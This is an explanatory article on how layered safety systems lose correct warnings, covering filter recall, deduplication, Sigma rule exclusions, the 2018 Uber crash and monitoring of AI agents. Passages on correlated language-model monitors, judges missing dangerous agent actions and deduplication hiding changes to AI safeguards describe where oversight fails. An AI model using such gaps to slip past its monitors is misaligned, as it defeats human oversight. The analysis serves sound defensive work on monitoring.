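# How layered safety systems lose the warnings their own monitors raise

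## How an alert can be raised correctly and still be lost

A layered safety system looks for harmful events in stages. First, a monitor, which can be a person or a program, watches some activity and raises alerts. An alert is a record that a particular event or session may be harmful, and it does not stop anything by itself. Later stages merge it with similar alerts, score it, compare it with a list of exceptions and place it in a queue. A reviewer then closes it, investigates it or passes it to someone with the authority to act. Companies use these systems to find intruders in their computer networks, banks to find suspicious payments, and AI developers to find dangerous uses of their models.

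Engineers call the stages near the monitor upstream and the stages near the final action downstream. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) divides the two at the point where an alert is created. In a security operations centre, the team and tools that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, upstream detectors turn raw records into alerts. Downstream, software and analysts filter the alerts, rank them, group related ones into incidents and interpret the result. These later stages receive only the events that the detectors found, and they can still discard any of them.

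### Three kinds of failure

When a harmful event passes through a layered safety system and nobody acts, one of three failures has occurred. The monitor may never have run, as when a company installs detection software on its laptops but not on an old server, and an intruder uses the server. The monitor may have run but rated the intruder's commands harmless. Or the monitor may have correctly flagged the commands, but a later stage dropped the alert. This last failure is suppression, which covers any step after detection that keeps an alert from reaching someone who could act on it, or delays it until acting is useless.

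A missing monitor, a missed event and a suppressed alert look alike from outside, because in each case there is damage and no response, but they need different remedies. Wider coverage fixes a missing monitor, and a better detector fixes a missed event. Neither helps with suppression, because the correct alert already existed. A more sensitive detector may even make suppression worse by sending more alerts into the same filters and queue.

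A suppressed alert often leaves a log entry, with a status such as "closed" or "merged", that shows what the monitor found. But somebody has to look for that entry, and a closed alert raises no further alert to prompt them.

### Why most alerts are false

Harmful events are usually a small share of what a monitor sees, and that share, called the base rate, strongly affects how likely an alert is to be right. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), explains the effect with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the test flags about 100 healthy people for each sick person it finds. People who commit the base-rate fallacy ignore how rare the disease is and greatly overestimate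 that chance.

Axelsson then applied the same reasoning to a small computer installation whose logs grow by 1,000,000 records a day. Suppose two attempted intrusions occur each day and each leaves traces in ten records. Grouped in tens, the records make 100,000 events, two of them hostile. A detector that catches both intrusions and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. For two thirds of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate has to fall to one in 100,000. The detection rate matters much less. At that same false alarm rate, 58% of alarms are still real even if the detector catches only 70% of intrusions.

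These figures are based on assumptions about a hypothetical site, but later measurement is consistent with them. Ndichu and colleagues cite one large security operations centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks.

Axelsson also considered how people respond to false alarms. No experiments on security staff existed at the time, so Axelsson drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. A security officer who received that many false alarms would learn to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. Designers therefore put further stages between the monitor and the person to remove false alerts before anyone reads them.

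### One day of alerts, worked through

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions a day and 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions (a recall of 0.9) and 1% of harmless ones (a false positive rate of 1%). On an average day it raises 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. The operators add a filter that closes 98% of the false alerts and 30% of the true ones.

| Per day | Monitor alone | Monitor and filter |
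|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 9 | 6.3 |
| False alerts | about 10,000 | about 200 |
| Precision (share of alerts that are true) | 0.09% | about 3% |
| End-to-end recall (share of harmful sessions that lead to an alert someone can act on) | 90% | 63% |

The improvement in precision can be calculated using odds. According to *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of security testing with language models, each stage multiplies the odds that a flagged item is harmful by its pass rate for harmful items divided by its pass rate for harmless ones. The odds start at about 1 to 100,000. The monitor multiplies them by 90 (0.9 divided by 0.01) and the filter by 35 (0.7 divided by 0.02), which brings them to about 3 to 97.

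The filter loses 2.7 true alerts a day, or nearly 1,000 a year. That is almost three harmful sessions lost for every one that the monitor misses. Ordinary dashboards don't show this loss. They typically show the number of alerts waiting, the time taken to close them and the share of reviewed alerts that turned out to be real, all of which improve when the filter is added. The 2.7 alerts lost each day are among roughly 9,800 closed ones, about one in 3,600, and nobody investigates closed alerts to find out which were true.

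Medical statisticians have the same problem, which they call partial verification. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes screening programmes in which only people who test positive get the definitive examination. The records therefore don't show how many sick people tested negative, and accuracy estimates that ignore this gap are biased.

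The 30% loss is a severe assumption. According to Ndichu and colleagues, filters in production are typically required to lose less than 2% of true alerts. At 2%, the filter in the example would lose about one true alert every five or six days, and end-to-end recall would be 88%. But an operator who has never examined the closed alerts has no good way to tell whether a filter loses 2% or 30%. Reviewers would see about nine true alerts a day with the first filter and about six with the second, and either number looks plausible to someone who does not know that there were ten harmful sessions.

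### Multiplying recall along the chain

A stage can only pass on what reaches it. End-to-end recall is therefore the product of each stage's recall on what the stage before passed to it:

end-to-end recall = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Here r₁ is the monitor's recall on all harmful events, r₂ is the share of the monitor's true alerts that the next stage passes on, and so on to the last stage. In the example the product is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

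Viola and Jones (2001), in *Robust Real-time Object Detection*, designed a face detector that ran each patch of an image through as many as 32 tests and rejected the patch at the first one it failed. They defined the detection rate of each test "on the examples that get through to it" and multiplied these rates to get the rate for the whole detector. Long chains are appealing because ten tests that each let through 30% of the patches without faces will together pass only about six in a million. But if each test keeps 99% of the faces that reach it, the ten together keep about 90%, so a loss that looks negligible at each test adds up to about one face in ten.

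The early tests in a chain remove the easy cases, so the later ones face harder images than a fresh sample would contain. Viola and Jones therefore measured the chain as a whole. Each time they added a test, they ran the entire detector on a separate set of images and lowered the new test's threshold until the detector found enough faces.

Multiplying recall figures that were measured separately for each stage can overestimate or underestimate the combined recall. Fanshawe and colleagues give data on ten patients with bowel cancer who each took the same stool test twice. The first test was positive for nine of them and the second for eight, so multiplication predicts that 72% would be positive on both. The actual figure was 80%, because all eight who were positive the second time were among the nine who were positive the first time. The correct calculation uses the second test's recall among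 those nine, which is 8/9, and 9/10 × 8/9 gives 8/10. Ten patients are too few to establish how good the test is, but they are enough to show the error.

The separate figures were too pessimistic in that case, but they are too optimistic when the second stage is weak on the events that the first is good at finding. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* states the general rule that, among people who were positive on the first test, the second has a higher sensitivity (the medical word for recall) if the two tests tend to agree and a lower sensitivity if they tend to disagree. Suppose the filter's 70% in the worked example had come from a test on all harmful sessions, including those the monitor misses. End-to-end recall could then be anything from 60% to 70%.

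When the monitor and the filter are the same language model with different instructions, they tend to make the same mistakes, so the filter lets through many of the false alerts it was meant to remove. *Agentic Security* calls such a pair "one detector with extra latency". Shared mistakes also matter when checks work side by side and any one of them can stop an AI agent's action, because multiplying their individual miss rates then underestimates how often they all miss. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions both missed 5.2% of them, whereas independent errors would have given 1.1%.

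Even the range of 60% to 70% holds only if each stage performs as well in live use as it did in its test. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this assumption with 14 radiologists. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the radiologists' ordinary work, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The researchers acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory also differed in other ways, but the result fits earlier experiments in which people who seldom met a target became less willing to report one. A reviewer who finds 88% of harmful cases in a test set that is half harmful may well find only 70% in live use, where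 such cases are rare.

### Where alerts disappear

The simplest place to lose an alert is a confidence gate, a rule that drops or holds every alert that scores below a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a correct alert that scores 0.74 is dropped or held. Operators often set the threshold to give reviewers a manageable number of alerts, but that number is a poor guide to how many harmful events score just below the threshold.

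Aggregation, which combines several scores into one, can hide a high score before it reaches a gate. Suppose an AI agent works through a task in 200 steps and, in one of them, copies a password file to an outside address. The monitor scores that step 0.99 and each of the others 0.05. The session's average is 0.055, hardly different from that of a harmless session. Taking the highest score instead would preserve the warning, but harmless sessions would be more likely to cause false alarms the longer they ran. If one harmless step in 1,000 scores above 0.9 by accident, about 18% of harmless 200-step sessions will contain at least one such step.

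Averaging across monitors also has mixed results. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compared flagging a request if either monitor in a pair did with averaging the ranks that the two gave it. For one pair, averaging cut missed requests from 163 to 133 out of 344. But it worsened every pair that included Llama Guard 3, a weak monitor whose poor rankings pulled down those of its stronger partner.

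Deduplication combines alerts that look like repeats into one, usually within a time window. Imagine that at nine in the morning an administrator's script sets off a rule on a server. An analyst recognises the script and closes the alert. At eleven an intruder sets off the same rule on the same server. If the system groups alerts by rule and server for 24 hours, it may add the intruder's activity to the count on the closed alert without showing anyone a new one. *Suppress detection alerts*, part of Elastic's documentation for its security software, describes a setting that can determine the outcome. Closing an alert normally ends the grouping, so the eleven o'clock event would produce a new alert, but an administrator can make the grouping continue until the window ends.

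An exclusion is a written exception that stops a detection rule from alerting in a stated circumstance. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) describes one from a public collection of rules. The rule warns when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of the antivirus program Defender. Defender upgrades remove and re-create these tasks, so each upgrade was raising an alert. In December 2022 a maintainer therefore excluded every account whose name ends in a dollar sign, which marks an account as belonging to a machine rather than a person. The change was sensible and took a few lines, but it also lets an intruder who gains control of a machine account delete the tasks without triggering that rule.

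An exclusion in such a rule counts as suppression because the original pattern still matches the event, and a condition someone added later cancels the match. It may resemble a missed detection, since it takes effect before any alert exists. Other systems apply the exception after the alert is raised. Oracle's *Automatic Alert Suppression* describes software for monitoring financial activity in which an analyst can have the system close all new alerts of a given type about a particular customer or other entity. The closed alerts remain available for audit, and staff can reopen them. An exclusion inside a detection rule leaves no such record, so a mistake is much harder to discover.

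An overloaded queue loses alerts even when no rule discards them. If 400 alerts arrive in a day and three reviewers can each read 80 in a shift, 160 go unread. If the reviewers start with the newest, some of the older alerts may never be read. If they start with the oldest, they may not see a warning about a data theft in progress until two days after the data are gone. Ndichu and colleagues use "uninvestigated rate" for the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision.

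Recall figures can hide this kind of loss when they count a referral to a human as a catch. In Yang's tests, one judge referred 47 of 560 dangerous actions for human review, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether referrals counted as catches or misses. Yang had no data on whether a human would have dealt with the referrals.

Finally, a reviewer can read a correct alert in time and still close it. An analyst sees a warning about a login from a new country, remembers that the employee is travelling, and moves on, but the person logging in was a thief. Reviewers can make such errors even when the evidence is not obscure. In the experiment by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic, but all six readers in the laboratory session found seven of them. Airport security staff and drivers also tend to miss rare targets, according to *Reducing the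 low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which describes the effect as difficult to reduce.

### What an unfiltered queue loses

If the reviewers in the worked example can read only 250 alerts a day, removing the filter would make them miss more true alerts. They would face about 10,000 alerts a day, and if they picked at random, they would read 2.5% of them, including an average of 0.22 true alerts. End-to-end recall would be about 2%. With the filter, they can read every remaining alert, including an average of 6.3 true ones. That is 28 times as many, even though the filter discards 30% of the true alerts.

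The operators could also use the filter's score to rank alerts instead of closing them. Reviewers would then read the same 206 or so alerts and have time for the next 44, while the rest stayed open. This would recover a little of the loss and keep the low-ranked alerts from looking as if someone had dealt with them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides evidence that people do badly when they must review everything. Claude Code is a programming agent that used to ask its user for permission before many actions, and users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after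 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own code. But only a very large correction would close the gap between 13.6% and 89%. The classifier still let through about one dangerous command in nine.

Besides reducing the reviewers' workload, a filter that raises precision from 0.09% to 3% could raise their recall, if experts miss fewer targets when targets are more common. The size of the gain is uncertain because 3% is still low, close to the 2% at which Axelsson expected people to stop caring about the alarm. Operators who see their reviewers lose interest have good reason to add another filter. If the second filter performed as well as the first on the remaining alerts, it would leave 4 false alerts and 4.4 true ones, raising precision to 52%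 but lowering end-to-end recall to 44%. This estimate is optimistic because the false alerts that survive the first filter are likely to be the ones that most resemble true ones.

How strict a filter should be depends on the people who read its output. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed an automatic monitor and a human operator as two imperfect detectors whose errors partly overlap. Designers usually set the monitor's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the monitor alone. In the analysis, that threshold was not the best one for the monitor and operator together, and Sorkin and Woods expected large gains from setting it with the operator's workload in mind.

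## The Uber test car that delayed its own emergency response, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to delay its response for one second.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US federal agency, investigated the crash, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. It drove itself along mapped routes while an Uber employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Radar, cameras and lidar (which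 measures distance with laser light) detected objects. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", predicted its path, and changed the car's speed or course if that path crossed the car's.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None | None |
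| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, as are all later entries) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
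| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends, warning sounds, gradual slowdown planned |

The car had slowed from about 45 mph to 40.5 mph by the time the warning sounded, but only because its route included a right turn ahead. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched off the self-driving system. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, the data do not show whether the emergency slowdown had started by then. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

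### How reclassification discarded her track

The software predicted an object's path from the usual goal for that type of object and the positions the sensors had already recorded for it. The goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, was normally to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

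Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and treated the object as new. A single position gives neither speed nor direction, so when the classification changed from "other" to vehicle 4.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds it had a short track again and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Then the classification changed once more. By the time the software recognised the emergency, the sensors had been detecting her for 4.4 seconds, but it had never used all those positions together. It had treated one person as a series of new objects, which is the opposite of the error deduplication can make when it mistakes two events for one.

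The software mispredicted Herzberg's path even when it kept her tracking history. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, it consistently classified her as a bicycle but still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. According to the NTSB, the prediction also failed because the software never classified her as a pedestrian and because Uber had not designed it to consider that a pedestrian might intend to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the measured movement of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they had encountered people crossing this way.

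This first loss was strictly a missed hazard rather than a suppressed alert, because the sensors had detected an object but no stage had yet flagged a collision.

### How the delay worked

The second loss was true suppression, because the software had recognised the danger. What Uber called "action suppression" applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software held back its planned braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take control during that second.

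If the hazard was still there afterwards, the software checked whether braking within those two limits could prevent the crash. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise it sounded a warning and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

Uber told the NTSB it feared that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. Sudden braking is dangerous when other cars are following. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. These rear-end collisions make Uber's concern easier to understand, although the investigators did not say whether needless braking had caused any of them.

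However, the delay began only when the car already needed more braking than the software was allowed to use. If the obstacle was real and stayed in the way, waiting a second could only increase the braking needed. The delay was therefore useful when the alarm was false, the obstacle moved or the car could steer around it. In most other emergencies, avoiding the crash depended on the operator.

### What Uber relied on instead

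Uber expected the operator to notice a hazard without help, and the software gave no signal when the delay began. Two months after the crash, Fortune (2018) quoted the NTSB's preliminary finding that the system "is not designed to alert the operator". The NTSB's final report describes a warning that sounded after the delay, 0.2 seconds before impact.

The operator was watching a television programme on a phone. Video showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it.

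The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to an automatic system that rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Long experience of uneventful cases prepares people poorly for the exception, as with the radiologists who missed more cancers when cancers were rare. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, after a tablet made the recording simpler. A camera in the car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the video.

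The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Fortune reported Uber's early explanation that this would "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". Uber and Volvo later told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Uber had removed one automatic safeguard and restricted another, and relied on the same operator to make up for both.

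### How much the delay explains

Removing only the delay would probably not have saved Herzberg. The software would still have calculated that it could not avoid the crash within its braking limits, so it would have sounded the warning and started the gradual slowdown 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator looked up about 0.2 seconds after that point anyway, which was too late to prevent the crash.

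The delay mattered more in combination with the limits on braking, as a rough calculation from the investigators' figures shows. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was moving at 43 mph, about 73 feet from the point of impact. Uber limited how fast braking could build up, so reaching the maximum braking it allowed would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. Braking immediately within both limits would have lowered the impact speed from 39 mph to the low or middle 30s. But police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 68 feet. With no delay and no limits, it might just have stopped in time or, allowing for the time real brakes take to respond, hit her at low speed.

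The NTSB did not calculate the delay's share of the blame, but it examined several versions of the crash in which something else was different:

- **Volvo's system left on.** Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and the car was at the edge of the system's 43 mph operating range for pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, staged the crash with a dummy on a test track, and there too a standard XC90 either stopped in time or slowed significantly.
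- **An attentive operator.** Investigators estimated that she would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. The road was lit and nothing blocked the view.
- **Uber's later software.** Uber replayed the crash with a version from September 2018, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, and the new version contained many changes, so the result does not isolate the benefit of keeping an object's history.

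In each version, the warning or the braking came before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The failure to predict Herzberg's path therefore did more harm than the delay, because it used up over four seconds and left the later stages little time to respond.

The investigators accepted that briefly delaying a response "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. They objected to combining that delay with a design that would not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, and to having so few other safeguards. They concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing causes included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency, all of which the investigators traced to an inadequate safety culture. They also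 cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then the software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had also shortened the action suppression delay, tested the effect, and then removed the delay entirely. The software could now brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash, and braking could build up four times as fast.

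Volvo's warning and braking systems now stayed on. Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command would take priority. Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also created a separate safety department.

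Uber told investigators that removing the delay had not increased hard braking for false alarms. This does not show that the delay was unnecessary in Tempe, where the cars drove at up to 45 mph. Uber had changed much of the software at the same time, and a slower car has more time to check a hazard before it needs to brake hard.

### Later findings on false braking

The faults in the Tempe car's 2018 system are no guide to how self-driving cars behave in 2026, but manufacturers still have to weigh false braking against missed hazards. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph and killed three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the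 driver to keep watching the road.

Above 65 mph, the cruise control in these cars does not slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this limit because the sensors can misidentify signs and bridges as stopped cars, and unnecessary sudden braking can endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual does not specifically mention this limit. The exclusion depends on speed and, unlike Uber's delay, does not expire after a second.

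The cars also had a separate automatic emergency braking system, which worked at higher speeds but requested braking only when it had enough confidence that an object was a threat. In Philadelphia, it detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, but its confidence was too low to request braking. It needed less confidence to issue a warning, and requested one in the last 0.2 seconds. Separate thresholds make sense because a false warning does less harm than a false emergency stop. Uber's delay, by contrast, held back both the warning and the braking.

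The gate made little difference to the outcome in Philadelphia. The car covered about 42 feet in those 0.4 seconds, and full braking could have slowed it by only about 8 mph. The NTSB found that both crashes were probably beyond what the cars' collision-avoidance systems could handle. It said the probable cause of each crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction and, in Philadelphia, alcohol as well.

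A federal safety standard issued in 2024 will limit what manufacturers can do to avoid false braking. It applies to most new cars from September 2029 and covers driving at night. Automatic braking will have to prevent collisions with stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph and with pedestrians at up to 45.4 mph, slightly above the Tempe car's speed. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes must activate before a collision with a vehicle ahead, but the standard does not specify how much they must slow the car, so manufacturers can still wait for more certainty before braking at the speeds where Ford considers false detections most likely.

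## Exceptions and deduplication in security operations

Ford's engineers set one limit on what their cars would brake for. Security teams routinely write similar exceptions because many of their alerts correctly describe activity that turns out to be permitted.

### What fills the queue

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 115 million alerts from the security operations centre of a supercomputing facility at the University of Illinois. One network monitoring tool raised all of them between 2018 and 2022, at a rate of 24,000 to 134,000 a day. The security team had nine members. For the last 20 months of the period, the researchers sorted the alerts by cause:

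| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that succeeded | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt that failed | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Correct match on legitimate activity | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The 49% is a minimum, since the researchers counted only alerts with clear evidence of a legitimate cause. Outside testers the centre had hired to probe its defences set off 2.7 million alerts, and its own vulnerability scanners nearly 200,000. A more accurate detector would not remove these alerts, because a scan by the security team looks much like a scan by an intruder. Someone who knows the organisation has to tell the system which scans to ignore.

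That knowledge is easily lost. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the centre's automatic blocking system and never documented.

The blocking system dealt with about 45% of alerts, which still left nearly 14,000 a day. The 1,114 alerts from successful attacks came from three incidents. A break-in through a misconfigured database produced 1,101 of them. In another, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, and the tool raised a single alert, one of 24,921 that day. Grouping repeated alerts would have made the database break-in easier to handle, but one badly drawn exception could have removed the tool's only warning of the cryptocurrency mining.

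### How an exclusion changes a rule

A detection rule is a pattern that software compares with each new log record, such as a login or a program starting, and the software raises an alert if the record matches. Sigma is a common format for writing these rules. SigmaHQ is a public collection of more than 3,000 Sigma rules that security products can convert into their own query languages. About one in five of the SigmaHQ rules contains an exclusion.

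The main part of the rule about deleted Windows tasks, described earlier, is the selection, which looks for seven terms in task names. Originally, every match raised an alert. To exclude machine accounts, the maintainer left the selection unchanged, added a second part called the filter, and changed the alert condition from "selection" to "selection and not filter".

A maintainer can extend an existing filter without changing the rule's condition. In November 2021, a maintainer did this to a rule that warns when a program opens the memory of the Windows process that handles login credentials. One filter already listed three harmless programs that had been causing false alarms, and the maintainer added a fourth in a one-line change.

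### Nine years of exclusions

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced what happened to such exclusions between December 2016 and April 2026. They examined 8,234 revisions to the detection logic of 2,355 Sigma rules. Nothing in the collection marks a revision as an added exclusion, so they wrote a test that compares each version of a rule with the one before and counts three things:

- E, the number of conditions in the rule's exclusions
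- V, the number of values listed in those conditions
- S, the number of conditions in the selection that restrict what it matches

A revision counts as an added exclusion if E rose, or if E stayed the same and V rose, provided that S did not rise. The condition on S is needed because maintainers who extend a rule to a new kind of event often add an exclusion to limit alerts from the new part, and the revised rule covers more than it did before. V is included because 31% of the exclusions the test found were values added to an existing list, which a comparison of the rules' structure would miss.

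One of the researchers checked the test by hand on 120 revisions, without seeing the maintainers' explanations or the test's verdicts. The researcher agreed with the test on 48 of the 58 added exclusions that could be judged, a precision of 0.828. The estimated recall was 0.911, but it depends heavily on 13 revisions from the largest group, the 5,861 in which the test had found no change to the exclusions. The researcher found no missed exclusions among the 13, and a single one would have lowered the estimate to about 0.70. In 27 of the 120 cases, the researcher could not tell from the text whether the revision had narrowed the rule.

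The maintainers' notes offer some independent support. Words such as "false positive" or "noisy" appear in 31% of the notes on added exclusions that the researchers could match to a revision, compared with 3% of the notes on revisions that neither added nor removed an exclusion.

Over the nine years, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. The average number of exclusions per rule also rose, from under 0.1 in the early years to 0.57 by 2026, so the growth of the collection does not explain the trend. Initial tuning of new rules accounts for only some of the exclusions, since maintainers added more than half of them after the rule's first year.

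The researchers could follow 1,584 exclusions from the day a maintainer added them. Using survival analysis to allow for those added too recently to have a long history, they estimated that 97% were still in force after a month, 90% after a year and 86.7% after three years. The true figures may be higher, because the test can count an exclusion as removed when a maintainer withdraws a different one from the same rule.

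Maintainers did not seem to prioritize the exclusions that mattered most. Sigma rules carry labels from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and a quarter of the techniques in the collection have only one rule. If maintainers weighed the consequences, they would presumably revisit an exclusion in such a rule sooner than one in a rule backed by a dozen others. Of the 71 exclusions in rules that were the only one for a technique, 63 (89%) were still in place, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) in other rules, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). With only eight removals in the smaller group, the comparison could miss a moderate difference, but it shows no sign that these rules received extra attention.

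### Why nobody removes them

A maintainer with a noisy rule has few good options besides an exclusion, which takes minutes to add and keeps most of the rule. The maintainer usually can't decide to remove the harmless program that sets the rule off. Rewriting the rule takes time and may be impossible if the log contains nothing that separates harmless from harmful cases. Lowering the severity leaves just as many alerts, and deleting the rule gives up the detection altogether.

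Whoever is dealing with the noise that day therefore adds the exclusion, but no one is responsible for removing it later. Removing it is also harder, because someone would have to find out why the exclusion exists, whether the original problem persists and whether anything else now depends on it.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also suggest that an exclusion prevents its own review, because analysts usually reconsider a rule after it raises an alert, and an excluded event raises none. The rule still fires on other events, so it appears to be working. Of the removals, 76% happened within a year and almost none after two years, which fits this explanation. The researchers offer it as a hypothesis, since they did not ask maintainers why they left exclusions in place.

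An exclusion may also remain because it is still needed, for example if the backup program that caused the false alarms is still running. The study cannot distinguish these exclusions from ones that maintainers forgot, because whether an exclusion is still needed depends on the network where the rule runs.

A broad exclusion can stay in place even when the maintainer who added it wanted it narrowed. One rule warns when a program loads a Windows component that backup software uses and that ransomware uses just before encrypting files. Of the 27 exclusions in the rule's history, 24 are still in force, and maintainers only changed the spelling of the other three. In October 2022 a maintainer excluded entire program folders and left a comment asking users of the rule to replace the folders with the specific applications they ran. The exclusion was unchanged three and a half years later. With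 an expiry date, someone would at least have had to decide whether to keep it.

These figures describe a public collection, and the rules that companies run may differ. A company that copies the SigmaHQ rules inherits their exclusions, including those for software it has never installed, but its staff can delete them or add their own. The count also leaves out a feature that Sigma introduced in August 2024, which lets one exclusion apply to many rules at once. The researchers observed no attacks, so they cannot say how many warnings anyone has missed because of these exclusions.

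### Suppression after a rule has fired

Deduplication, unlike an exclusion in a rule, acts on alerts that already exist. It depends on the time window and a key, which is the set of details that must match for two alerts to count as repeats, such as the rule, the account and the computer. Throttling is similar but caps how many alerts a rule can raise in a given time. Correlation groups different alerts that seem to belong to the same attack, such as several suspicious actions by one user on one machine.

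Palo Alto Networks' *AI safeguards were modified* describes a rule that raises an alert when a cloud account changes the safeguards on an AI model, with a deduplication period of five days. A team adjusting its content filters might make dozens of changes in a week, and few analysts would want a separate alert for each. But if the deduplication key consists of only the rule and the account, and an intruder uses a developer's account to switch off a filter on Thursday, the system may add that change to an alert that an analyst closed on Monday, as with the administrator's script in the earlier example. If the key also included the filter's name, a change to a different filter would produce a new alert, but the team's ordinary work would also produce more alerts.

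*Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of rules for detecting network intrusions, found that rules without throttling caused significantly more work for analysts, as did rules that failed to distinguish successful attacks from unsuccessful ones. A security operations centre that applied the study's design principles reduced its workload while maintaining coverage, which suggests that better-written rules can replace some later filtering.

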